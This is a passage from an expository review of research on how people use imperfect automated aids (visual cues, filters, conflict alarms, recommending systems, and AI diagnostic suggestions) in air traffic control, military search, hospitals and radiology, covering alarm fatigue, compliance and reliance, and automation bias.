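A cue also takes up part of the view. A head-mounted display saves people from looking down at a handheld screen, but its symbols lie on top of the scene they have to search. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) compared these two drawbacks in two experiments in which people looked for hidden targets in the distance while monitoring information close by.

When the display was sparse, people detected cued targets better with the helmet display than with the handheld screen, however precise the cue was. The helmet display had no advantage for uncued targets. When it also showed information irrelevant to the task, people detected targets less well than with the handheld screen, and this disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

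In Warden's virtual reality experiment, people did better with the small map when it sat 20 degrees below their line of sight than when it was in the middle of the view. Clutter is the easiest of the three drawbacks to fix, because a designer can move or delete a symbol without having to change how much people trust the cue.

### What people remember of the scene

If cues draw attention away from the surroundings, people should remember less of what was there. Kumaran, Bullock and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall*, sent 24 people wearing headsets into an outdoor area to find 24 virtual gems hidden among real and virtual objects. Each person searched with each of three aids (arrows above the gems, a radar display and a compass bar) and with no aid.

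All three aids improved the search, and participants liked the arrows best. They also had to respond whenever they heard a particular word, and they did this less well with the compass. At the end, they had to say which objects had been in the area and whether these were real or virtual. They recalled fewer of the real ones.

The experiment cannot show that the aids caused the poorer recall of real objects, because everyone took the memory test once, after searching both with and without aids. The gems were also virtual, so people had good reason to pay more attention to virtual objects with or without an aid. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need a memory test after each kind of search, or a group that never had an aid.

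### Cueing through a night without sleep

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied how fatigue affects performance with automatic cues in 36 military personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants searched sonar images in four sessions over 24 hours without sleep, starting at 7 a.m.

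In three of the sessions, the software drew dashed circles around likely threats. It missed some threats and circled some harmless objects. The other session had no circles and took place in the morning or early evening of the first day, while people were still alert.

The circles did not measurably help alert operators, who found 79 per cent of the main threats with or without them. Sessions averaged 103 minutes with circles and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference was weak.

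Two features of the task may explain why the circles did not help. The circles marked only one of the three types of object that operators had to find, so operators still had to search the whole sea floor. Operators also had to click on each circle and accept or reject it before recording the object in the usual way.

Detection stayed steady through the night. Operators with circles found 79 per cent of the main threats by day, 81 per cent after midnight and 78 per cent the next morning, while their sessions shortened from 103 minutes to 84 and then 73. But nobody searched without circles at night, so the circles may not be the reason. In an earlier study by the same group, operators maintained their performance through a similar night without cues. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are the more likely explanation.

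The operators did get worse at judging their own work. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 in the daytime to 2.5 the next morning, while confidence in their correct detections stayed about the same. This matters because commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or neutralise a threat.

Trust in the circles fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the software performed equally well throughout. This did not change how people used them. They accepted 27 per cent of the wrong circles by day and 23 per cent the next morning, a difference that was not reliable. The navy keeps the software's accuracy secret, so it is unclear how close these operators came to making the best use of it.

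### Can a less reliable cue be safer?

In two of these experiments, Yeh and Wickens's simulation and the letter searches by Moher and colleagues, people detected unexpected or unmarked targets better when the cues were less reliable. This is probably because people who have seen a cue fail keep looking elsewhere. One could therefore argue that occasional errors keep an aid's users alert, while a nearly perfect aid leaves them unprepared for its rare failures.

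The argument holds for each unmarked target, but an unreliable cue also leaves more targets unmarked. For every 100 Ts in the letter experiment, people missed about 8 of the 75 circled Ts and 15 of the 25 uncircled ones when the circles were accurate, or 23 in all. When the circles were inaccurate, they missed 4 of the 25 circled Ts and about 29 of the 75 uncircled ones, or 33 in all. The inaccurate circles were harmless because they were nearly useless. People found 67 per cent of the Ts with them and 63 per cent without any circles, which was not a significant difference.

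Inaccurate circles can be better overall if there are important targets that the aid can never mark. If people miss these at the same rates as the uncircled Ts, 58 per cent with accurate circles and 38 per cent with inaccurate ones, they would find one more in every five with inaccurate circles. There would have to be about 49 such targets to make up for the 10 additional misses among the 100 ordinary ones. If there were only five, each would have to matter about ten times as much as an ordinary target. Some would matter that much, such as a nuclear weapon, which according to Warden was the unexpected target in some of Yeh's earlier experiments.

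Even then, making the aid worse is a crude way to keep people searching. Moher and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on marks more when the marks are on the screen from the start than when they appear after a first decision. They also describe an experiment in which people told to ignore the cues made fewer errors when the cues were wrong, though some over-reliance remained.

A third option is a larger, less precise cue. Warden cites experiments by Greenwood and Parasuraman in which small, precise cues worked best when cues were reliable, and larger ones worked best when cues were unreliable. A shaded area on the radar display would make the controller look at several aircraft, and would be wrong less often than a circle around one pair.

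### Filtering

Cues leave everything else on the screen, whereas filters dim or hide it. Filtering can save a lot of search time, but if the software removes the wrong item, people can't find it however carefully they look.

The letter experiment allows a rough comparison between highlighting items and hiding the rest. With circles that were right 75 per cent of the time, people found 78 per cent of the Ts, including 42 per cent of the uncircled ones. If the software had hidden every uncircled letter instead, and people had still found 89 per cent of the remaining Ts, they would have found 0.75 × 0.89, or 67 per cent, of all the Ts. That is only slightly more than the 63 per cent they found with no aid, and at any reliability below 0.63 / 0.89, or about 71 per cent, the filter would have been worse than no aid. Good software can be far more reliable than this, and people might do better with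 fewer letters to look at. But at any given reliability, highlighting leaves people some chance of finding the targets the software misses.

A filter's errors are also hard to notice. Someone who sees a T outside the circle learns that the circles are not always right and can adjust. A controller who never sees the aircraft that the software removed can't learn this way, and may trust the filter more the longer nothing seems wrong. The controller may discover the error only when a pilot calls or another alarm sounds.

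People may overlook greyed-out items even though they remain on the screen. In the eye-tracking study by Li and colleagues, people's eyes skipped the faintest letters, and people tended to miss the same ones again on a second showing. Radar displays are much tidier than letters on a noisy background, so moderate dimming may do no harm. But if a designer dims aircraft until they no longer distract the controller, the controller may stop looking at them. Testing should therefore include cases in which a dimmed aircraft turns out to matter.

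A button that restores hidden items helps only a person who already suspects that something is missing. People can suspect this more easily when the filter follows a simple rule. A controller who has hidden all aircraft above 40,000 feet knows what is missing and can bring them back before clearing an aircraft to climb. If the software instead hides aircraft that it predicts will not conflict with anything, the controller has to repeat the prediction to know when to doubt it, and the data needed for that are no longer on the screen.

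## Alarms: how misses and false alarms change the speed of response

Unlike a cue, which helps someone who is already searching, an alarm is meant for someone busy with something else, such as a controller talking to one pilot while two other aircraft converge. With a perfect alarm, the controller could ignore the converging pair until the alarm sounded and then respond at once. Real alarms sometimes fail to sound when they should (misses) and sometimes sound when they shouldn't (false alarms), and people adapt differently to each error.

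### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well a person or device can tell a signal from everything else. If two aircraft are going to conflict, a conflict alarm that sounds is a hit, and one that stays silent is a miss. If the aircraft are not going to conflict, an alarm that sounds is a false alarm, and one that stays silent is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of conflicts in which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless encounters in which it sounds.

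Both rates depend on the alarm's sensitivity, which is how well its software separates conflicts from harmless encounters, and on its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it sounds. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, gives an example with 40 signals and 60 non-signals, in which an alarm makes 32 hits and 24 false alarms. The hit rate is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate 0.4, so *d′* is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. An alarm that does no better than chance has a *d′* of 0.

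Better data or better software raises *d′*, but moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* says that designers usually set the threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm.

### Why most alarms from a good system can be false

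Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 encounters between aircraft are conflicts, and an alarm has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Its *d′* is 3.3, which is very good.

| | Conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, which gives the alarm a positive predictive value of 16 per cent. The value is low because harmless encounters outnumber conflicts by 99 to 1, so false alarms outnumber true ones even though only a small fraction of harmless encounters set off the alarm. Only 5 of the 9,410 encounters without an alarm are conflicts.

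The alarm is right in 9,500 of the 10,000 encounters, a reliability of 95 per cent, but an alarm that never sounded would be right in 99 per cent of them.

Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be true. If the hit rate falls to 80 per cent and *d′* stays the same, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.7 per cent. The alarm then sounds for 80 conflicts and 71 harmless encounters, so slightly more than half of its alarms are true, but it misses 20 conflicts instead of 5.

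The FAA's Conflict Probe, which warns controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, comes close to the first of these cases. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) analysed tests of it on about 17,000 encounters from recorded traffic near Washington, with the flight times shifted to create conflicts. The existing software had a hit rate of about 92 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 8 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of its alerts were true. The best modified version raised the share of true alerts to 20 per cent, or four false alerts for every true one.

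Some of those false alerts may have been useful. In the tests, two aircraft were in conflict only if they came within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. An alert for a pair that would pass slightly further apart therefore counted as false, although many controllers would want to watch that pair.

### Compliance, reliance and trust

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm: compliance, which means acting when it signals a problem, and reliance, which means not acting or checking when it signals no problem. A compliant controller turns to the radar display as soon as the alarm sounds, and a reliant one leaves the display alone until then.

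Compliance and reliance are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. A nurse who distrusts a heart monitor may still respond to all its alarms because the hospital requires it. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. Even if this is right, a questionnaire about trust can't replace measuring what people do.

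Given this distinction, false alarms should lower compliance, so that people respond slowly to alarms or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses should lower reliance, so that people check the raw data more often and do worse on their other tasks. If people adapt sensibly, neither error should have the other's effect.

Responding to an alarm can be sensible even when most alarms are false. In the example above, there are about five false alarms for every true one, so responding is worthwhile if failing to respond to a conflict is more than five times as bad as responding to a false alarm. This is plainly the case when the conflict could lead to a collision. But a controller who expects a false alarm still has reason to finish another job first.

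### What a simulated drone flight showed

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested the prediction with an eye tracker in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Their 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, looked for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm for the failures, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were 60 per cent reliable. One of the unreliable alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

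| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to first look at the gauges, when busy | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Response time to a failure, when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

False alarms delayed pilots' first look by almost 12 seconds and their response by about 7 seconds more than that. Wickens and colleagues attribute the extra delay to pilots checking the gauges before they believed the alarm. Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked as promptly when it sounded as pilots with a perfect alarm. The rest of the time, they watched the gauges even more than pilots with no alarm, and they tended to find fewer ground targets.

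The pilots who got false alarms spent about twice as much time looking at the gauges as those with a perfect alarm, although their alarm missed only one failure. This result does not fit the pattern, and these pilots seem to have relied on the alarm less as well.

When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and even the poor alarms cut the response time from 7.2 seconds to between 3.0 and 3.4. But the same alarms were worse than none when pilots most needed help, while they were inspecting a target.

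### False alarms can damage both

A drone experiment by Dixon and Wickens, with ten failures and five added errors that were either misses or false alarms, had also suggested that the two kinds of error act largely separately. But its measures of the pilots' other tasks were too coarse to settle the matter. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, therefore gave 32 students a continuously scored task, which was to hold a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One imperfect alarm made 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other made 32 misses and no false alarms.

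Misses did not reduce compliance with the alarm. When it sounded for a real failure, students whose alarm sometimes missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. Students whose alarm sometimes sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an alarm needed on similar trials.

False alarms also reduced reliance. Students with false alarms tracked the target significantly worse than students with a perfect alarm, even on trials when their alarm stayed silent. They had no reason to watch the gauge during silence, because their alarm never missed a failure. Before any alarm or failure, they tracked at least as poorly as students whose alarm missed failures.

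Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to regard the whole system as faulty. The frequent interruptions may also have disrupted tracking. Another possibility is that students prepared to use the gauge because they could expect an alarm, which came in 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because a student who had already looked at the gauge should have responded faster, not slower.

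The experiment was also an extreme case. Only 40 of the 72 alarms (56 per cent) were true, and half of all trials contained a failure, so the alarm gave almost no information and students were right to check it. The experiment shows that false alarms can reduce reliance, but they might reduce it much less with a more accurate alarm.

Schuler's meta-analysis of experiments in which people did two tasks at once supports a weaker version of Meyer's distinction. People more often complied with alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms was true, and relied more on silences when a larger share of them was correct. They checked the aid more often when it performed worse.

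### Slow responses and missing responses

False alarms can make people respond slowly or not at all, depending partly on whether they can check the alarms. Schuler describes four experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant. The experimenters kept the alarm's sensitivity and threshold constant but changed how often faults occurred, so that the share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

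When participants had no way to check an alarm, many of them ignored alarms that were usually false. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But when the experimenters made the other task harder, participants began to ignore alarms again.

The average response time excludes ignored alarms, just as it excludes missed conflicts in a search, so it may even get shorter when people start to ignore the alarms they would have answered slowly.

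### Where the 70 per cent figure comes from

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon published a synthesis of experiments on imperfect alarms and similar aids, to find out how reliable an aid must be before it helps. Their answer, about 70 per cent, became a common rule of thumb. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 because the study had tested several levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

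This method ignores how large each benefit or harm was. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effects measured in standard deviations, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and obtained

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect is zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval now runs from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, the data would not show a reliability at which aids change from helping to harming.

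Aids of similar reliability also had very different effects. In one of the drone experiments, aids that were 64 per cent reliable lowered performance by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. In an artificial search task, an aid that was 67 per cent reliable raised performance by about 3 standard deviations. This is not surprising, because the break-even point depends on how well people do alone and how quickly they can check the aid. In the earlier search through 28 pairs of aircraft, the break-even point was only about 29 per cent. Rein and colleagues point out that experienced controllers might need an aid that is far more than 70 per cent reliable, because they already perform well and have more to lose from interruptions.

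The 70 per cent figure is hard to apply to rare events. The existing Conflict Probe was 92 per cent reliable if every correct silence counted and 10 per cent reliable if none did. The higher figure includes silences about aircraft 24 miles apart, which no controller would worry about. An analyst could put the same system above or below 70 per cent by choosing which encounters to include.

### Conflict alerts for pilots and controllers

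In air traffic tasks, misses have tended to do more harm than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who tracked a target while watching a cockpit display for conflicts with other aircraft. The basic alert made 20 errors for every 80 aircraft in both experiments, with 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second.

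The pilots with more false alarms distinguished conflicts from harmless encounters much more accurately, with a *d′* of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and their tracking error was about 11 per cent lower. They responded about a second later in some conditions, but response times did not differ significantly overall. Waiting may have helped them, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, and some of it may reflect differences between the pilots, since each experiment used a separate small group.

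Professional controllers showed a similar but weaker pattern. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. Their performance fell when the aid was imperfect and tended to fall further when the errors were misses, though this difference was only marginally significant. Rein and colleagues calculated from a later paper by the same two researchers that certified controllers gained 0.49 standard deviations from an aid whose only errors were false alarms, and 0.07 from a somewhat less reliable aid whose only errors were misses.

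These results conflict with those of Dixon and colleagues, probably because the alarms were not equally trustworthy. About 70 per cent of the alerts in the second cockpit experiment were true, compared with 56 per cent of the alarms in the gauge experiment. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems in which most alerts are false. The Conflict Probe is such a system. Between 10 and 25 per cent of its alerts are true, and controllers generally think it gives too many false ones.

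### Hospital wards and control rooms

Intensive care monitors differ even more from the alarms in these experiments. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 per cent of monitor alarms were false. Nurses faced an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, or one every 4 to 10 minutes, and sometimes ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off.

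Hospital researchers often count actionable alarms, which require someone to intervene, instead of true ones. A monitor that correctly detects a brief dip in a patient's oxygen level gives a true alarm, but no one needs to act if the level recovers by itself. The 2025 paper *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23 per cent of intensive care alarms are actionable.

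Staff who hear many such alarms may become desensitised to them, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. The counts do not prove that this slows their responses, and *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* reports the link only as a suggestion by researchers. The link is plausible given how participants in the chemical plant experiments behaved when busy. But wards with many alarms also tend to have sicker patients and busier nurses, so a slow response may come from workload alone. A nurse who can see that the patient is fine may also be right not to hurry. A fair test would compare responses to equally urgent alarms after many and after few non-actionable ones, with workload held constant.

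Process plants also face floods of alarms. One remedy is alarm rationalisation, the removal of alarms that are not critical. Another is to detect when an operator is struggling. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled failures in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some measures from the plant's logs of operator activity helped predict whether people would deal with an alarm successfully. A control room could use such measures to offer help early, without making operators wear eye trackers.

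### Likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm shows how likely an event is, for example with amber for a possible conflict and red for a probable one. This should weaken the cry-wolf effect, because people can respond at once to high-likelihood alarms and finish what they are doing before they check low-likelihood ones.

In the 10,000 encounters, the system could give a strong alarm above the higher threshold and a weak one between the two thresholds. The 590 alarms would then divide into 151 strong ones, of which 53 per cent are true, and 439 weak ones, of which 3 per cent are true. The software would be no more sensitive than before, but a controller would know which quarter of the alarms to treat as urgent.

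Experiments have found smaller and less consistent benefits. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues compared two-level and four-level alarms over about 8,000 trials with only six students. According to Schuler, the four-level alarm helped only when the students' tracking task was difficult. Wickens and Colcombe cite a search experiment in which likelihood information improved accuracy, though participants had no other task. In a 2017 radar experiment that Schuler describes, a likelihood display changed where people looked and how readily they reported a submarine, but did not help them tell submarines from other objects.

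The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments did not benefit overall from a three-level alert. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7 per cent higher with it than with a simple alert. In the second, they were less accurate with it when tracking was difficult, the condition in which Sorkin's students had benefited.

The design of the alert may explain this. In the first experiment, 81 per cent of the strongest alerts were true, barely more than the 78 per cent for the simple alert. The middle-level alert was true about half the time, which matched the overall rate of conflicts, so pilots had an extra signal to interpret that didn't help them judge whether there was a conflict. These experiments are a poor test of likelihood alarms for rare events, where weak and strong alarms can differ far more in how often they are true.

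A simpler approach is to tell people in advance how often the alarm is right, which is its positive predictive value. Schuler reviews an experiment in which people made more appropriate use of a device for identifying friendly soldiers when they knew this value. In another experiment, knowing the alarm's hit rate and correct rejection rate did not improve performance. Those rates are of little use without the base rate, and few people can combine the three. Researchers gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians worked out the predictive value correctly in only 10 per cent of cases when the information was given as probabilities, and in 46 per cent when the same information was given as counts, such as 95 true alarms and 495 false ones.

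## Aids that recommend a decision: speed, checking and wrong advice

A conflict alarm warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are converging but leaves the controller to decide what to do. Some software also proposes an action, such as stopping one aircraft's climb at 31,000 feet. Researchers call a description of the situation "status information" and a proposed action a "recommendation" or "command". Either can be wrong, and the controller then has to notice the error before passing it on to a pilot.

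### Status against recommendation

Three older experiments suggest that people cope better with wrong status information than with wrong recommendations. In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An imperfect aid gave some participants the aircraft's identity, some a recommendation about engaging it, and some both. The aid's errors hurt people's performance more when it recommended an action than when it gave only the identity.

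Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two displays meant to help pilots respond to ice on their aircraft. Ice can form on the wings or on the tail, and the two call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges the location can make things worse. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do with the controls. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong. The drop in performance was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

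Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 people a military targeting task that involved matching friendly units to enemy targets. One aid organised the information, and three others recommended pairings, ranging from a full ranked list to a single best choice. Each aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. People decided faster with correct advice than with no aid. At 80 per cent reliability, wrong advice from the three recommending aids reduced accuracy more than wrong output from the information aid. At 60 per cent, wrong output reduced accuracy with both types.

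The usual explanation is that status information leaves the person to work out the response. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" may notice, while deciding what to do, that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with ice there. If the message is "reduce power" instead, the pilot can comply without thinking about the ice.

Some of the advantage of status aids may need no psychological explanation. Suppose a status aid and a recommending aid are equally reliable, each wrong in 20 of every 100 cases. Some status errors are harmless because the right action is the same anyway. For example, a controller who reads that two aircraft will pass one mile apart will separate them, which is still the right action if the true distance is two miles. If a quarter of the status errors are harmless, only 15 can lead to a wrong action, while all 20 wrong recommendations can.

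### When a wrong picture misleads as much

Status information protects people only if they can compare it with something else. A pilot can't see the tail from the cockpit to check a status display, and Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did worse with a wrong status display than with none. Wrong cues did similar harm in Warden's headset experiment, although they only pointed to an object and the target was present.

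*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) also complicates the case for status information. In the experiment, 142 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions along the route. Some students saw only these raw data, while others also saw the software's calculated scores, which were sometimes wrong. Everyone did half the missions with a recommendation and half without.

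Students told right from wrong calculations better without a recommendation, as the usual explanation predicts. But they chose vehicles faster and more accurately with a recommendation, and the calculated scores significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with them. The safer design therefore depends on whether rare but serious errors matter more than average accuracy.

People can read the evidence correctly and still act on an aid's wrong estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined how trainee radiologists read breast images alongside an AI estimate of the patient's risk. When the estimate was wrong, trainees who had put the image in the right diagnostic category still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4 per cent of cases. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management,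 occurred in only 4.3 per cent.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, or following an aid in place of one's own search and judgement, leads to two kinds of mistake:

- An error of omission is a failure to act because the aid gave no prompt. A controller misses a conflict because the software did not flag it.
- An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt. A controller sends an aircraft into another's path because the software proposed it.

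In the terms used for alarms, omission errors come from too much reliance on an aid and commission errors from too much compliance with it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, found both in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it failed to announce (omission errors). They also followed its wrong recommendations (commission errors), even when other instruments, which they knew to be always right, contradicted it. People without the aid monitored better.

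A person can make a commission error because they didn't look at the other instruments, or because they looked but gave the readings too little weight. These causes need different remedies, because making the instruments easier to read helps only people who would otherwise not look.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. A simple calculation shows how much checking that is. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the cost of acting on wrong advice, and *v* the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile if

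(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *v*

Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, and a 5-second check catches 80 per cent of its errors. Checking is then worthwhile if acting on wrong advice would do harm equivalent to losing more than 125 seconds. At 99 per cent reliability, the threshold rises to 625 seconds. The harm from a possible collision far exceeds both thresholds, but a clerk sorting routine forms might reasonably stop checking. Relatedly, Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that researchers cannot call people complacent for missing a failure unless they know how often an ideal observer would have looked.

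### How common is automation bias?

Counting how often people agree with a wrong aid overstates how often the aid misled them, because some would have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and the final diagnosis matched its error in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without the AI had also been wrong, while the other 12 had changed from right to wrong.

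Diagnoses changed from correct to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of the 120 cases, but most of the 120 had no correct diagnosis without the AI. Since 26 of the final diagnoses were correct, at most 39 could have been correct without it, so at least 31 per cent of those (12 of 39) changed to the AI's error. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same slide. Across the whole trial, the AI still helped far more often than it harmed, as 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right.

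*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias "in its purest form" in about 7 per cent of cases. The best-known radiology experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), looks much more alarming. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

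These figures overstate the harm compared with having no aid, because they compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, which had presumably raised it. They also come from a simulated product that was wrong far more often than the lung pathology system. Still, a fall of about 37 percentage points among the most experienced readers is hard to explain by the choice of comparison alone.

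### The attentional account

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both result from attention shifting away from the raw data. When people use an aid that is nearly always right and have other tasks to attend to, they begin to check the aid less, or look at the data without taking them in. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less. When the aid fails, they miss an event or follow wrong advice.

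The account explains why experts are also susceptible, and why practice and instructions do not reliably prevent the problem. It also fits the classic 1993 complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people missed failures of a consistently reliable system when they had other tasks to do, but not when monitoring was their only job.

The main objection to explaining automation bias by a shortage of attention is that people also show the bias when they have only one task. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites evidence that this happens and that the bias increases as checking the aid becomes more complex. A hard check may strain attention even without a second task, but this reply makes the account harder to test, because almost any failure to check properly can then count as a shortage of attention.

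If attention is the cause of automation bias, time pressure should also make the bias more common. It did not in *Stuck on Suggestions*, but there were too few cases of bias to rule out an effect. The pathologists' performance did fall more under time pressure than the pressure alone would explain.

In other cases, people seem to defer to the aid rather than fail to pay attention. The trainees who changed a patient's management after classifying the image correctly had evidently attended to it. In a study of brain scans, two radiologists said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted. Drawing their attention to the scan would not remove that pressure. Inattention probably explains many omission errors and some commission errors, but people who defer to an aid despite disagreeing with it need the authority to overrule it.

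### Reading times with AI advice

That study of brain scans also shows how time and error can change together. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each read 20 scans twice, once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. Average reading time fell from 179 seconds without the AI to 136 seconds with it. The table shows results without the AI, then with it.

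| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 228 → 164 s | 157 → 126 s | 154 → 118 s |
| Aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity (patients correctly cleared) | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
| Wrongly marked vessels rated "certainly" free of an aneurysm | 19 → 7 of 30 | 18 → 14 of 30 | 19 → 19 of 30 |

The inexperienced radiologists saved the most time and found every aneurysm, but false marks misled them most. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings with the AI, compared with 9 without it. The very experienced radiologists read about a quarter faster and showed no sign of being misled. Each group had only three readers, so these differences may partly reflect the individual radiologists.

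Kim and colleagues did not report separate times for right and wrong marks. Many of the readers assumed that the software would miss very little, but the experiment included no scans in which the AI missed an aneurysm, so it could reveal commission errors but not the omission errors that a hurried search would cause.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports radiography results separately for right and wrong advice. Participants interpreted images before and after seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap of the image areas that contributed to it. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, the rise was 13.0 points and the fall was 9.6. With these effects, the AI would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about 26 per cent of the time, or 42 per cent for students. Both thresholds are far below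 acceptable clinical reliability, so average accuracy is a weak test of whether an aid is safe.

*World of ScoreCraft* (Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, 2025) tested advice outside imaging, on sleep recordings. Sixteen technologists classified half-minute segments by sleep stage, and in some sessions half the segments came with a suggestion. Correct suggestions raised accuracy and incorrect ones lowered it, whether they were labelled as coming from a person or an AI. All of them came from a person. The technologists took only about 2 seconds per segment on average, so an aid could save them little time once they had read the suggestion.

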